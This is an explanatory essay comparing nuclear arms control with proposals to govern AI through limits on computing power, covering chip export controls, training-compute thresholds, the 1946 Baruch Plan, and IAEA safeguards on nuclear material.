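# Nuclear arms control, biotechnology oversight and limits on computing power for AI

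## What the comparison between uranium and computing power claims

Since 1945 governments have tried to limit the spread of nuclear weapons mainly by controlling the materials that go into them. Nobody can build a bomb without highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and few states can make either. Materials are harder to control in biotechnology, because microbes multiply and laboratory equipment is common, so scientists and governments have relied mostly on rules of conduct. The largest artificial intelligence (AI) models need enormous amounts of computing power, or *compute*, which comes from specialised chips. Many proposals for governing AI treat those chips roughly as arms control treats uranium.

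### Two production chains

A nuclear explosion needs fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is fissile uranium-235. Mills crush the ore and extract a concentrate called yellowcake. Chemical plants turn the yellowcake into a gas, and an enrichment plant spins the gas in thousands of centrifuges to separate the slightly lighter uranium-235 from the rest. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while bomb designers want around 90%. Plutonium, the alternative to enriched uranium, forms in reactor fuel during use. A reprocessing plant dissolves the spent fuel and separates the plutonium chemically.

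An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called *weights* or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers start with random weights and run a program that repeatedly feeds the model data, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce those errors. This computation is called a *training run*, and for the largest models it uses thousands of AI chips in a data centre for weeks or months. Running the finished model to get answers or actions from it is called *inference*.

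*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares the two chains in an appendix, roughly as follows.

| Stage | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Uranium ore | Silicon wafers and chip-making machines |
| Intermediate good | Yellowcake | AI chips |
| Plant | Enrichment plant | Data centre |
| Hard step | Enrichment (or reprocessing) | Training run |
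| Product | Fissile material for a bomb | Model weights |

The comparison is imperfect, as Sastry and colleagues concede. Uranium passes through centrifuges and ends up in the bomb, while chips stay in the data centre and process data, so an AI chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium. This difference matters for policy because a state that gives up its fissile material has given up the core of its bomb, but a developer that gives up its chips after a training run still has the model and needs far fewer chips to run it.

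### Counting the computation

The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. A rule of thumb gives the size of a training run:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more, for a total of six. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The formula leaves out computation after this main training phase, such as further training by trial and error.

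The length of the run depends on the number and speed of the chips. The H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second in a number format common in training. If a developer gets 40% of that, 10,000 H100s finish the example in about 18 days and 1,000 finish it in about six months. A limit on how many chips someone owns therefore primarily limits how fast they can train a model. Sastry and colleagues note that, similarly, the enrichment capacity of a state's centrifuges is the main determinant of "breakout time", the minimum time the state needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

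Inference takes little computation per answer, but popular services produce so many answers that the total is comparable to that of a training run. Inference uses roughly 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so a thousand-token answer from the same model takes about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP, and the training run equals some 45 billion such answers. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud division, from 2021 or earlier, that inference made up 90% of its AI workload. The same chips can often handle both training and inference, so a busy data centre is not in itself evidence of a training run.

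### Three forms of compute cut-off

A *compute cut-off* is any rule whose limit is a quantity of computing power. It comes in three forms, and arguing about "compute governance" as though it were a single policy causes much confusion.

*Chip denial* means refusing to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to certain buyers. The United States did this to China in October 2022 and revised the rules a year later. The rules restrict hardware based on its performance, so the seller doesn't need to know what the buyer would have trained.

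A *reporting threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a developer has extra duties but may still proceed. The European Union's AI Act sets this threshold at 10^25 FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and the developer must assess and mitigate the risk and report serious incidents. An American executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025. The 70-billion-parameter example would have fallen below both general thresholds, at 63% of the European figure and about 6% of the American one.

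A *training cap* is an amount of training compute above which training is forbidden. So far, training caps have only been proposed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of enforcement methods for international AI agreements, defines the relevant threshold as the quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible. The parties then have to verify the use of all compute above it. They can set the limit as a total (FLOP) or as a speed (FLOP per second). These rules differ because a cluster under the speed limit can still reach a forbidden total if it runs for long enough.

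The three forms differ greatly in how much error they can tolerate. A reporting threshold set three times too low makes some companies do unnecessary paperwork, but a training cap set three times too high may permit the system it was meant to prevent, and one successful secret run could defeat the cap entirely. Chip denial can slow a rival even when some shipments get through, but it doesn't limit what companies in the selling country train. We can therefore learn little about the European threshold from evidence of chip smuggling, and a company's willingness to file reports is weak evidence that it, or its government, would respect a cap.

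### The argument for the comparison

At its simplest, the argument is that both technologies depend on an input that is costly, physical, countable and made by few firms.

Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. The amount of computation a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips, which is expensive. They would hardly have done so if smaller training runs had worked as well.

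Computing power also depends on physical hardware. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and whoever holds the chips can cut off a user's access. Data and algorithms can't be controlled this way because once someone has published them, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. The US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, in the 1970s and failed.

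The supply of chips looks even better suited to control than that of nuclear goods because fewer companies are involved. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips, the main type of AI chip. The Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chip manufacturing in 2020, with Samsung holding the rest. TSMC depended on a single supplier, the Dutch company ASML, for the lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. By comparison, Sastry and colleagues count between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, tries to control. However, the chip figures date from about 2020 to 2023, and Ansari warns that the period in which such concentration makes hardware controls workable is getting shorter.

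Chips are countable, but only someone with access to the machines or to honest records can count FLOP. Ansari found that the arrangements in the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical means of checking them. Sastry and colleagues' claim that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified" seems right for an inventory of hardware but too strong for a training run that someone wants to hide.

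Another reason for choosing compute is that the alternatives are worse. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being able to build a bomb. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) contrasts this with checking what an AI system can do, which requires an inspector about as capable as the system. Compute is an attractive stand-in for capability because an outsider can at least hope to measure it.

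OpenAI brought the comparison into mainstream politics. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes the safeguards of the IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, as resting on quantifying and tracking the nuclear material in a state's territory. The proposed AI body would have authority over any effort above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Tracking compute and energy use gave the three men "some hope" that the idea was practicable. Companies would begin voluntarily, and individual countries could follow.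 Models below the threshold would not need licences or audits.

This is more than a reporting threshold, since the agency could hold a system back, but it is no fixed training cap either. The three thought that stopping superintelligence outright would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. (They did float, separately, a collective limit on how fast frontier capability grows each year.)

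Three years later no such agency exists. In *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, an opinion piece that also argues from the IAEA precedent, Accascina (2026) complains that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work, and that no arrangement exists for evaluating training runs. The idea persists, though. Digital Journal published *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) in September, days before world leaders met at the UN.

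A cruder version of the comparison appears in the dispute over chip sales. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, likened selling advanced AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called this "lunacy", according to NDTV's *Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's 'Nukes To North Korea' AI Chip Analogy*. Huang's company sells the chips and Amodei's competes with Chinese developers, so both have a commercial interest in the dispute. Still, Amodei's analogy does equate chips with finished bombs, while the more careful version treats them as more like centrifuges.

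### How chips differ from uranium

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that both technologies need finite physical inputs but see few other important similarities. Their main objection is that civilian and dangerous uses are harder to separate in AI. A state can run nuclear power stations without making bomb-grade material, while a model that helps chemists design drugs might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. The nuclear distinction is less clear than they suggest. They say that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose, but France reprocesses spent fuel for its power stations, and the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make weapons material. Still, an inspector can measure enrichment from a sample. No comparable test separates a harmless training run from a dangerous one, and the same chips may also be used to simulate the climate or answer customers' questions.

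Sastry and colleagues point out that chips are harder to detect at ports and borders than nuclear material because they emit no radiation. They add that many nuclear inspection techniques depend on linking radioactive emissions to the exact composition of uranium or plutonium. Chip inspectors have to rely on other signs, such as serial numbers, purchase records and electricity use.

Unlike uranium, chips also improve from year to year. Physics fixes roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb requires, and better design can reduce the amount only so far. The compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling as methods and data improve (gains in *algorithmic efficiency*), and each new generation of chips delivers more operations for the money. A compute threshold fixed in a law or treaty therefore corresponds to greater AI capability over time and costs less to reach.

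Models can be copied, and this difference seems to weaken the comparison most. At two bytes per weight, the 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of weights. Bomb designs leak too, but a design without fissile material has often not been enough. Someone who steals a model's weights, or downloads them when the developer publishes them (an *open-weight model*), skips the training run. Controls on compute can therefore delay the first model of a given capability, but they do much less to stop people from copying it.

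Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in who controls them. States built nuclear weapons and still control them, whereas Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models from firms in 2023 and two from governments.

The nuclear half of the comparison also deserves some suspicion. Sastry and colleagues partly credit the nuclear regime for the low rate of proliferation and the absence of nuclear terrorism, but they also note that North Korea got its weapons partly through illicit networks and that the regime developed piecemeal in response to crises. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* reports on a *Foreign Affairs* analysis that goes further, warning that the nuclear model can make nuclear control look more successful than it was.

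### Whether an imperfect analogy is still useful

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works from the scholarly side of this debate. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language papers and reports, then followed up the reference lists of those she selected. Each work had to be mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging properly with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or argued for extending existing treaties to particular AI applications such as weapons.

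The studies fall into four problem areas. The first is the early years of a transformative technology, when scientists and governments began to foresee its effects. The second is international security, including races and deterrence. The third is international institutions and agreements, where the IAEA is a frequent model and verification is the recurring difficulty. The fourth and newest is domestic AI safety rules, for which the studies look for lessons in the regulation of nuclear power stations and other hazardous industries.

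Hatz's central finding is that much of this work does not depend on the two technologies being alike. Nuclear strategy supplies concepts. One proposal adapts mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals hold back because each could sabotage the other's AI projects. Nuclear history also supplies warnings, and differences between the technologies help here because people can learn from working out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. The history also makes bolder options easier to discuss. International control of compute is harder to dismiss as fantasy because serious people proposed something similar for atomic energy in the 1940s.

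This is a fair reply to critics who think that listing differences settles the matter, but a weaker defence of any particular policy. Hatz's selection rules favoured authors who had already found something to learn from the nuclear case, so it is not very surprising that the analogy proves productive in her sample. She also repeats a caution from the literature that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and that the nuclear case offers only a single run of events. The concepts and warnings can be useful even if a training cap turns out to be unenforceable. Whether a cap can be enforced depends on the particular differences, above all on how well outsiders can check training runs and how quickly model weights spread.

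## The 1946 plan to put atomic energy under international ownership

In January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission and asked it how the world could use atomic energy without building atomic bombs. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, needed a proposal, so a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants to write one. David Lilienthal, who had run a federal electricity agency, chaired the group. The other members were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who taught the others how a bomb works, and three company executives. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, as it became known, was finished in March and proposed that no country, including the United States, should own a uranium mine.

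### Why inspection looked hopeless

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously abandoned the obvious scheme they had started from, a treaty that banned the bomb and sent inspectors to check compliance.

A country making reactor fuel does mostly the same things as a country making a bomb. If states kept their own mines and plants and merely promised to stay peaceful, inspectors would have to work out what the owners intended. The consultants cite an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check staff as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists and probably students worked. Local people would resent them. Few capable engineers would want such a dreary job, and those who took it would fall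 behind the field. Yet the consultants thought inspectors had to know as much as the operators, because nobody can search for a factory whose working principle he has never heard of. Rivalry would make inspection harder still, because a government that suspects its neighbour of cheating has a reason to cheat first.

The consultants proposed to take the dangerous work away from states. An Atomic Development Authority under the UN would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that produced material for bombs. It would also do its own research on explosives, so that it always knew at least as much as anyone trying to cheat. States could still run power stations under licence. Ownership would also make the inspectors' job much easier. If only the authority could mine uranium, anyone else who opened a mine would be breaking the rules, and inspectors would not have to prove that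 the ore was meant for bombs. The consultants called such a violation a "red light".

This was plausible because no other natural material could sustain a chain reaction, and thorium was useful only to someone who already had uranium. Uranium also had few commercial uses in 1946, so a takeover of the mines would have upset few businesses. AI chips also have no substitute for now, at least for the largest models, but they have many commercial uses, so possession alone can't be treated as a sign of a violation. An authority for AI would have to own all the large clusters, including those used only to answer customers' questions. Otherwise it would have to find out what each owner was doing, which the consultants thought hopeless.

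They were less careful about "denaturing", mixing fissile material with another isotope to spoil it for bombs. They hoped this would make fuel safe enough for national power stations, though they admitted that a skilled state could undo it. Doubts spread quickly, and within two weeks of publication General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime Manhattan Project that built the bomb, had assembled a panel of scientists to review the idea, according to the US Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a history written to find lessons for technologies such as AI, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude that the hope was misguided and that the planners could plausibly have known it.

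### Baruch's version and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan at the UN. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" and rewrote the plan. He presented it on 14 June, and five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, offered a rival plan.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The authority owns them | The authority has "dominion", in a form that varies by deposit | States keep them |
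| Dangerous plants | The authority runs them | The authority runs them | States keep them and promise not to make bombs |
| American bombs | Production stops at some unspecified stage | The US gives them up once control works | The US destroys them within three months |
| Violators | Other states get early warning and can act | Swift punishment, with no veto | National courts punish; the veto stays |

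Baruch's main addition was punishment. According to the text in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he wanted penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants, and no permanent member of the UN Security Council would be able to use its veto to protect an offender. His reason was that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but a country that seized a plant on its own soil could have a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The consultants wanted to spread the authority's plants among many countries so that no state would end up with all of them if the scheme collapsed, but this also gave more countries a plant to seize.

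Baruch put a survey of the world's uranium among the authority's first tasks and American disarmament near the end. He inherited much of this order from Acheson's committee, though Zaidi and Dafoe treat it as one of his changes. In the letter that accompanied the consultants' report, the committee had already put raw materials first and explosives last, and had left open when the United States would stop making bombs.

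Gromyko rejected the plan on 24 July. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), an account sympathetic to Moscow, stresses that the new body would decide by majority vote and that the United States had the majority. The complaint had some substance, since ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan in December and only the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Their abstentions amounted to a veto because no scheme could work without Soviet participation. Talks continued until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952, as the LessWrong essay *you need to know about the baruch plan* recounts.

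### Why the talks failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more than enough causes. That seems right, but some of the causes explain the Soviet refusal and others explain why Washington never made a better offer.

The order of the stages was bad for Moscow, which would have had to reveal its uranium resources at the start while the Americans kept their bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could withdraw halfway through having given up very little. In a passage reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants accepted that full operation would eliminate nearly all of the American lead, but full operation was years away. Gromyko's plan had the same fault in reverse, since it would have required the United States to disarm within three months and rely on Soviet courts to punish Soviet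 cheating.

The Soviet Union was also well on the way to its own bomb. By October 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb. A government that expects to have a weapon within a few years has little reason to give it up in return for a promise. The documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable, so it is unclear whether Stalin would have accepted fairer terms. Zaidi and Dafoe admit that historians have done relatively little work on the Soviet side, where evidence would matter most.

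Secrecy did its damage mainly in Washington. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, had told the government in 1944 that the lead would last three or four years. The lead lasted four years. Groves's confidence rested partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which he wouldn't discuss, so few people could challenge him. Truman believed him, and a president who expects a long monopoly is in no hurry to bargain it away, especially if he doesn't know how small his arsenal is. The United States had about seven bombs around the end of 1946, though military planners had assumed 196 that January.

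Meanwhile, relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were collapsing. In February and March 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring, the diplomat George Kennan advised Washington against cooperation, the Soviet Union missed a deadline to withdraw its troops from Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. By mid-1946, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. A better sequence of stages might have saved the plan if the two countries had been wary allies, but with relations this bad it probably would not have.

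The public quarrel was about the Security Council veto, which was the least important issue. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they saw fit, including by going to war, regardless of any Security Council vote.

### Does control need a Hiroshima?

Zaidi and Dafoe's most hopeful lesson is that radical proposals can become respectable when a spectacular technology arrives during an international crisis. In 1946 the American government officially proposed giving up its most powerful weapon to an international body, which would have sounded absurd two years earlier.

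It is less clear that the explosion was necessary. The physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to pursue international control in 1944, and Bush and Conant suggested international inspection the same year. Neither proposal got far, but the bomb was then a secret, so the public couldn't demand action and few officials could discuss it. The bombing of Hiroshima both destroyed a city and revealed the technology, and the effects of the two can't be separated using a single case. Much of AI's development is public, so disclosure, at least, doesn't require a disaster.

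The shock of Hiroshima also did less for international control than people remember. In October 1945 American pollsters found 67% support for an agreement among the powers never to use atomic bombs, but only 17% for control through the Security Council. By June 1946 The Spectator (1946) had already expressed concern about how to keep the question before the public. Hiroshima also frightened Stalin, who expanded his own programme once he knew that a bomb could work. An AI disaster might lead governments to negotiate, but it would probably also show them what the technology can do.

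### Unequal terms and leaky secrets

A second lesson is that a rival will refuse any plan that locks in the leader's advantage. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) draw this lesson from the Baruch Plan and apply it to AI. It is too strong as a general rule, because many states later accepted a non-proliferation treaty that openly favoured the existing nuclear powers. The Soviet Union could refuse the Baruch Plan because it expected to catch up. The narrower lesson is that a rival close behind the leader will not agree to stay behind, which would apply to any country that expected to match American AI within a few years.

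The lesson about secrecy is better supported. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, estimates that key ideas leaked from the American and British programmes roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) counts over 1,500 investigations into unauthorised disclosures. Attempts at secrecy also revealed information. In 1940 Soviet scientists noticed that prominent American physicists had stopped appearing in the journals. After the war they compared two editions of an official American report, sentence by sentence, and learned about an important reactor problem from the one sentence the censors had removed.

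Ord concludes that AI developers have to do safety research while they build a powerful system. In his view, they can't plan to use their lead to make the system safe afterwards, because rivals would catch up too soon. He concedes that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully, perhaps because it could recruit so many communist sympathisers.

But a country can keep its lead for a time after its ideas are stolen. Soviet spies obtained the design of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and Soviet engineers tested one in 1949. Historians often credit spying with saving the Soviet Union one or two years, and *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that it could have built a bomb within a few years without spying. Much of the remaining work was industrial. Ord puts all the scientific work at 8% of the Manhattan Project's cost. Uranium supply was also a constraint, and the head of the Soviet programme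 thought that captured German stocks had brought forward his first plutonium reactor by about a year. Britain and the United States controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war, but low-grade ore was too common for that control to hold other countries back for long.

This modestly supports the case for chip denial. Control of a scarce input delayed a determined great power even when the secrets leaked, though only by a matter of years. The comparison applies to stolen methods but not to stolen model weights.

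The lessons drawn here about shocks and unequal terms rest on 1946 alone. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that one large accident could have changed the outcome, and they advise readers to study how decisions were made rather than treat the result as proof. Ord can compare five wartime programmes, but his evidence on spying comes almost entirely from one of them.

### Proposals for an international AI monopoly

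Emery-Xu and colleagues revive the consultants' idea under the name "International Monopoly" in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024). They compare it with a non-proliferation regime and with verified limits on development. They argue that verified limits may face problems with no technical solution, and they find no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The best reason for a monopoly is that if only one body may build the most advanced systems, governments needn't race each other or guess at the purpose of a rival's training run. The consultants made the same argument about atomic energy.

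The case against international ownership is stronger for AI than it was for atomic energy in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe note that more nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of retaliating, whereas the gains from more AI have no obvious plateau. A state that secretly broke an international AI monopoly might therefore gain far more than one that hid a few bombs. Private companies would also have to hand over their main business. Votes inside the organisation would matter more than the veto did in Baruch's plan, because if only the organisation had superintelligence, it might not need its members' armies to enforce its decisions.

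Other proposals are less ambitious. Some authors want a joint laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre. It would give a public body the expertise that the 1946 consultants thought essential, without confiscating anything. But without exclusive rights, it might become just another competitor. In 2024, O'Keefe proposed "Chips for Peace", a club rather than a monopoly. As Hatz summarises it, members would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI and jointly withhold essential inputs from non-members. The benefits give outsiders a reason to join, but a rival with its own chip industry may prefer to stay out.

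Rufo Guerreschi leads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which seeks a treaty led by the United States and China and is lobbying people who might influence President Trump. An agreement between the two leading powers would avoid years of bargaining among nearly two hundred governments, and a president's backing could move it quickly. But presidents change their minds. Truman was interested enough to put a plan before the UN, but he had lost interest by mid-1946.

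*Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, attributes the failure of the 1946 plan to states' reluctance to give up sovereignty and argues for making that sacrifice politically easier. The order of concessions seems a better place to start. Each side would have to give up something of similar value at each step and be able to check that the other had done the same. This is harder with AI than it was with bombs, because a country could keep a copy of any model it gave up.

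## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and nuclear inspections

The world ended up with roughly the arrangement that the consultants of 1946 had dismissed, in which countries keep their own nuclear plants and inspectors watch them. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", under which countries would get help with nuclear technology if they promised not to use it to make weapons. Governments founded the IAEA four years later to promote nuclear energy and check on its use. Most countries accepted full inspections only when they joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in 1970.

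### The bargain

The treaty treats its members unequally. The five states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but must not help anyone else get them. Every other member promises never to make or acquire nuclear weapons and lets the IAEA inspect all its nuclear material. In return, it may develop nuclear power, with help from members that already have it, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

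Moscow had refused Baruch's plan partly because the terms were unequal, yet it helped write this treaty. In Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues attribute this change to mutual vulnerability. By the late 1960s each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to keep the number of nuclear states small. Countries without the bomb gained some assurance that their neighbours would not acquire it, but they have complained for decades that the five recognised nuclear states are slow to disarm. The treaty's review conferences of 2015 and 2022 both ended without an agreed final document.

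The treaty left exporters much discretion. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on lists of sensitive goods and conditions for selling them. Since 1992 its members have generally refused to sell reactors and fuel to non-nuclear states that don't accept inspection of all their nuclear material. The group does make exceptions for large, important customers, as it did for India in 2008.

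### How inspectors follow the material

The IAEA calls its system *safeguards*. Each state first declares to the agency what nuclear material it has, where it keeps it and how its plants are laid out, and then reports every change.

Inspectors check the reports by drawing up a balance for each part of a plant:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material should be zero, but it rarely is, because instruments are imperfect and material sticks to pipes. This is a serious problem at a large plant. If a reprocessing plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and can measure the flow to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs, even if the plant keeps honest records.

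Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. They seal a container after measuring it, and if the seal is intact at the next visit, they know that nobody has opened the container. Cameras record activity in places such as the ponds where power stations store spent fuel. Inspectors then don't have to measure everything again at each visit.

They still visit, count items, weigh them and measure their radiation. Since they can't measure everything, they take a random sample, and the size of the sample depends on how much material they are afraid of losing. A standard approximation is

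n ≈ N × (1 − β^(1/d))

Here N is the number of items in the store, β is the acceptable chance of missing a theft, and d is the number of items a cheat would have to empty to get enough for a bomb. Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A cheat who needs 8 kg must empty four cans, and inspectors must test about 88 to have a 90% chance of finding at least one of those four. If 4 kg were enough for a bomb, the cheat would have to empty only two cans, and the inspectors would have to test about 137.

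The agency adopted environmental sampling in the 1990s. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories measure the isotopes in particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Enrichment plants leak such particles, and cleaning them all up is very hard, so samples can reveal enrichment that has already happened. In early 2023 inspectors at Fordow, an Iranian plant built inside a mountain, found particles enriched to 83.7%, although Iran had declared a maximum of 60%. Iran blamed an accidental fluctuation.

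### Why a bomb needs a minimum amount

The International Atomic Energy Agency plans its work around the *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (uranium enriched to 20% or more). The agency also sets a detection goal for each material, based on how long a state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a bomb.

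| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Days to weeks | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Days to weeks | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | One to three months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Three to twelve months | One year |

The one-month goal is less strict than it seems for the most dangerous materials, because a well-prepared state could finish the metal parts in less than a month.

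These quantities come from physics. Each fission releases two or three neutrons, and the chain reaction grows only if, on average, more than one of them splits another nucleus. A larger lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface because its volume grows faster than its surface area. A bare sphere of weapons-grade uranium must weigh about 50 kg to sustain a chain reaction, and a bare sphere of plutonium about 10 kg. Designers can use less if they surround the metal with a material that reflects neutrons or compress it with explosives. The mass required falls with the square of the density, so doubling the density cuts it to a quarter, but metals are very hard to compress.

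The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and the US Department of Energy has acknowledged that 4 kg could be enough for a bomb. The IAEA's figure of 8 kg allows for losses during manufacture and assumes a fairly simple design. The exact figure depends on judgement, but physics limits it to a narrow range that is the same for every country and has hardly changed since 1945.

Physics also explains why inspectors worry about uranium at 20%, which is far from the 90% that bomb designers want. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. An ideal plant has to remove 965 of the other 993 to reach 20%, and then only about 27 more to reach 90%. Engineers measure the effort more exactly in separative work units (SWU), using a function that assigns a value to uranium of each concentration x:

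V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

The work is the value of the product plus the value of the waste, minus the value of the feed, each multiplied by its mass in kilograms. For 25 kg of uranium-235, starting from natural uranium and leaving 0.3% in the waste, the formula gives these results:

| Enrichment | Uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235 | Work from natural uranium | Share of the work for 90% |
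|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 kg | 3,600 SWU | 67% |
| 20% | 125 kg | 4,790 SWU | 89% |
| 60% | 42 kg | 5,220 SWU | 97% |
| 90% | 28 kg | 5,360 SWU | 100% |

The table ignores uranium-235 lost in later steps, so a real plant would need somewhat more material at each level. Even making ordinary reactor fuel, which is enriched to up to 5%, takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach weapons grade. A state with a large stock of this fuel and plenty of centrifuges is therefore close to having a bomb, even if it follows every rule.

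### Nine nuclear states

In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 states would have nuclear weapons within a decade. Nine have them today. Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, credits a "robust nonproliferation regime" with limiting the number. A *Foreign Affairs* analysis, published in Russian translation by Minval, gives more of the credit to superpower pressure and cost. South Korea and Taiwan dropped their programmes after the United States threatened to withdraw military support, Sweden and Switzerland found the bomb too expensive, and Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies. South Africa built six warheads and dismantled them as apartheid ended.

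A president's forecast is weak evidence of how many countries would have built a bomb without the treaty, so the gap between the 25 he predicted and today's nine doesn't measure what the treaty achieved. The membership list is more informative. Five of the nine had tested a bomb before the treaty existed, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea is the only country that joined and then built a bomb. That is a good record, but it somewhat overstates the treaty's effect, since countries that badly wanted a bomb had good reason to stay out. The effects of pressure and inspection are also hard to separate, because a superpower can only pressure an ally over a programme it knows about.

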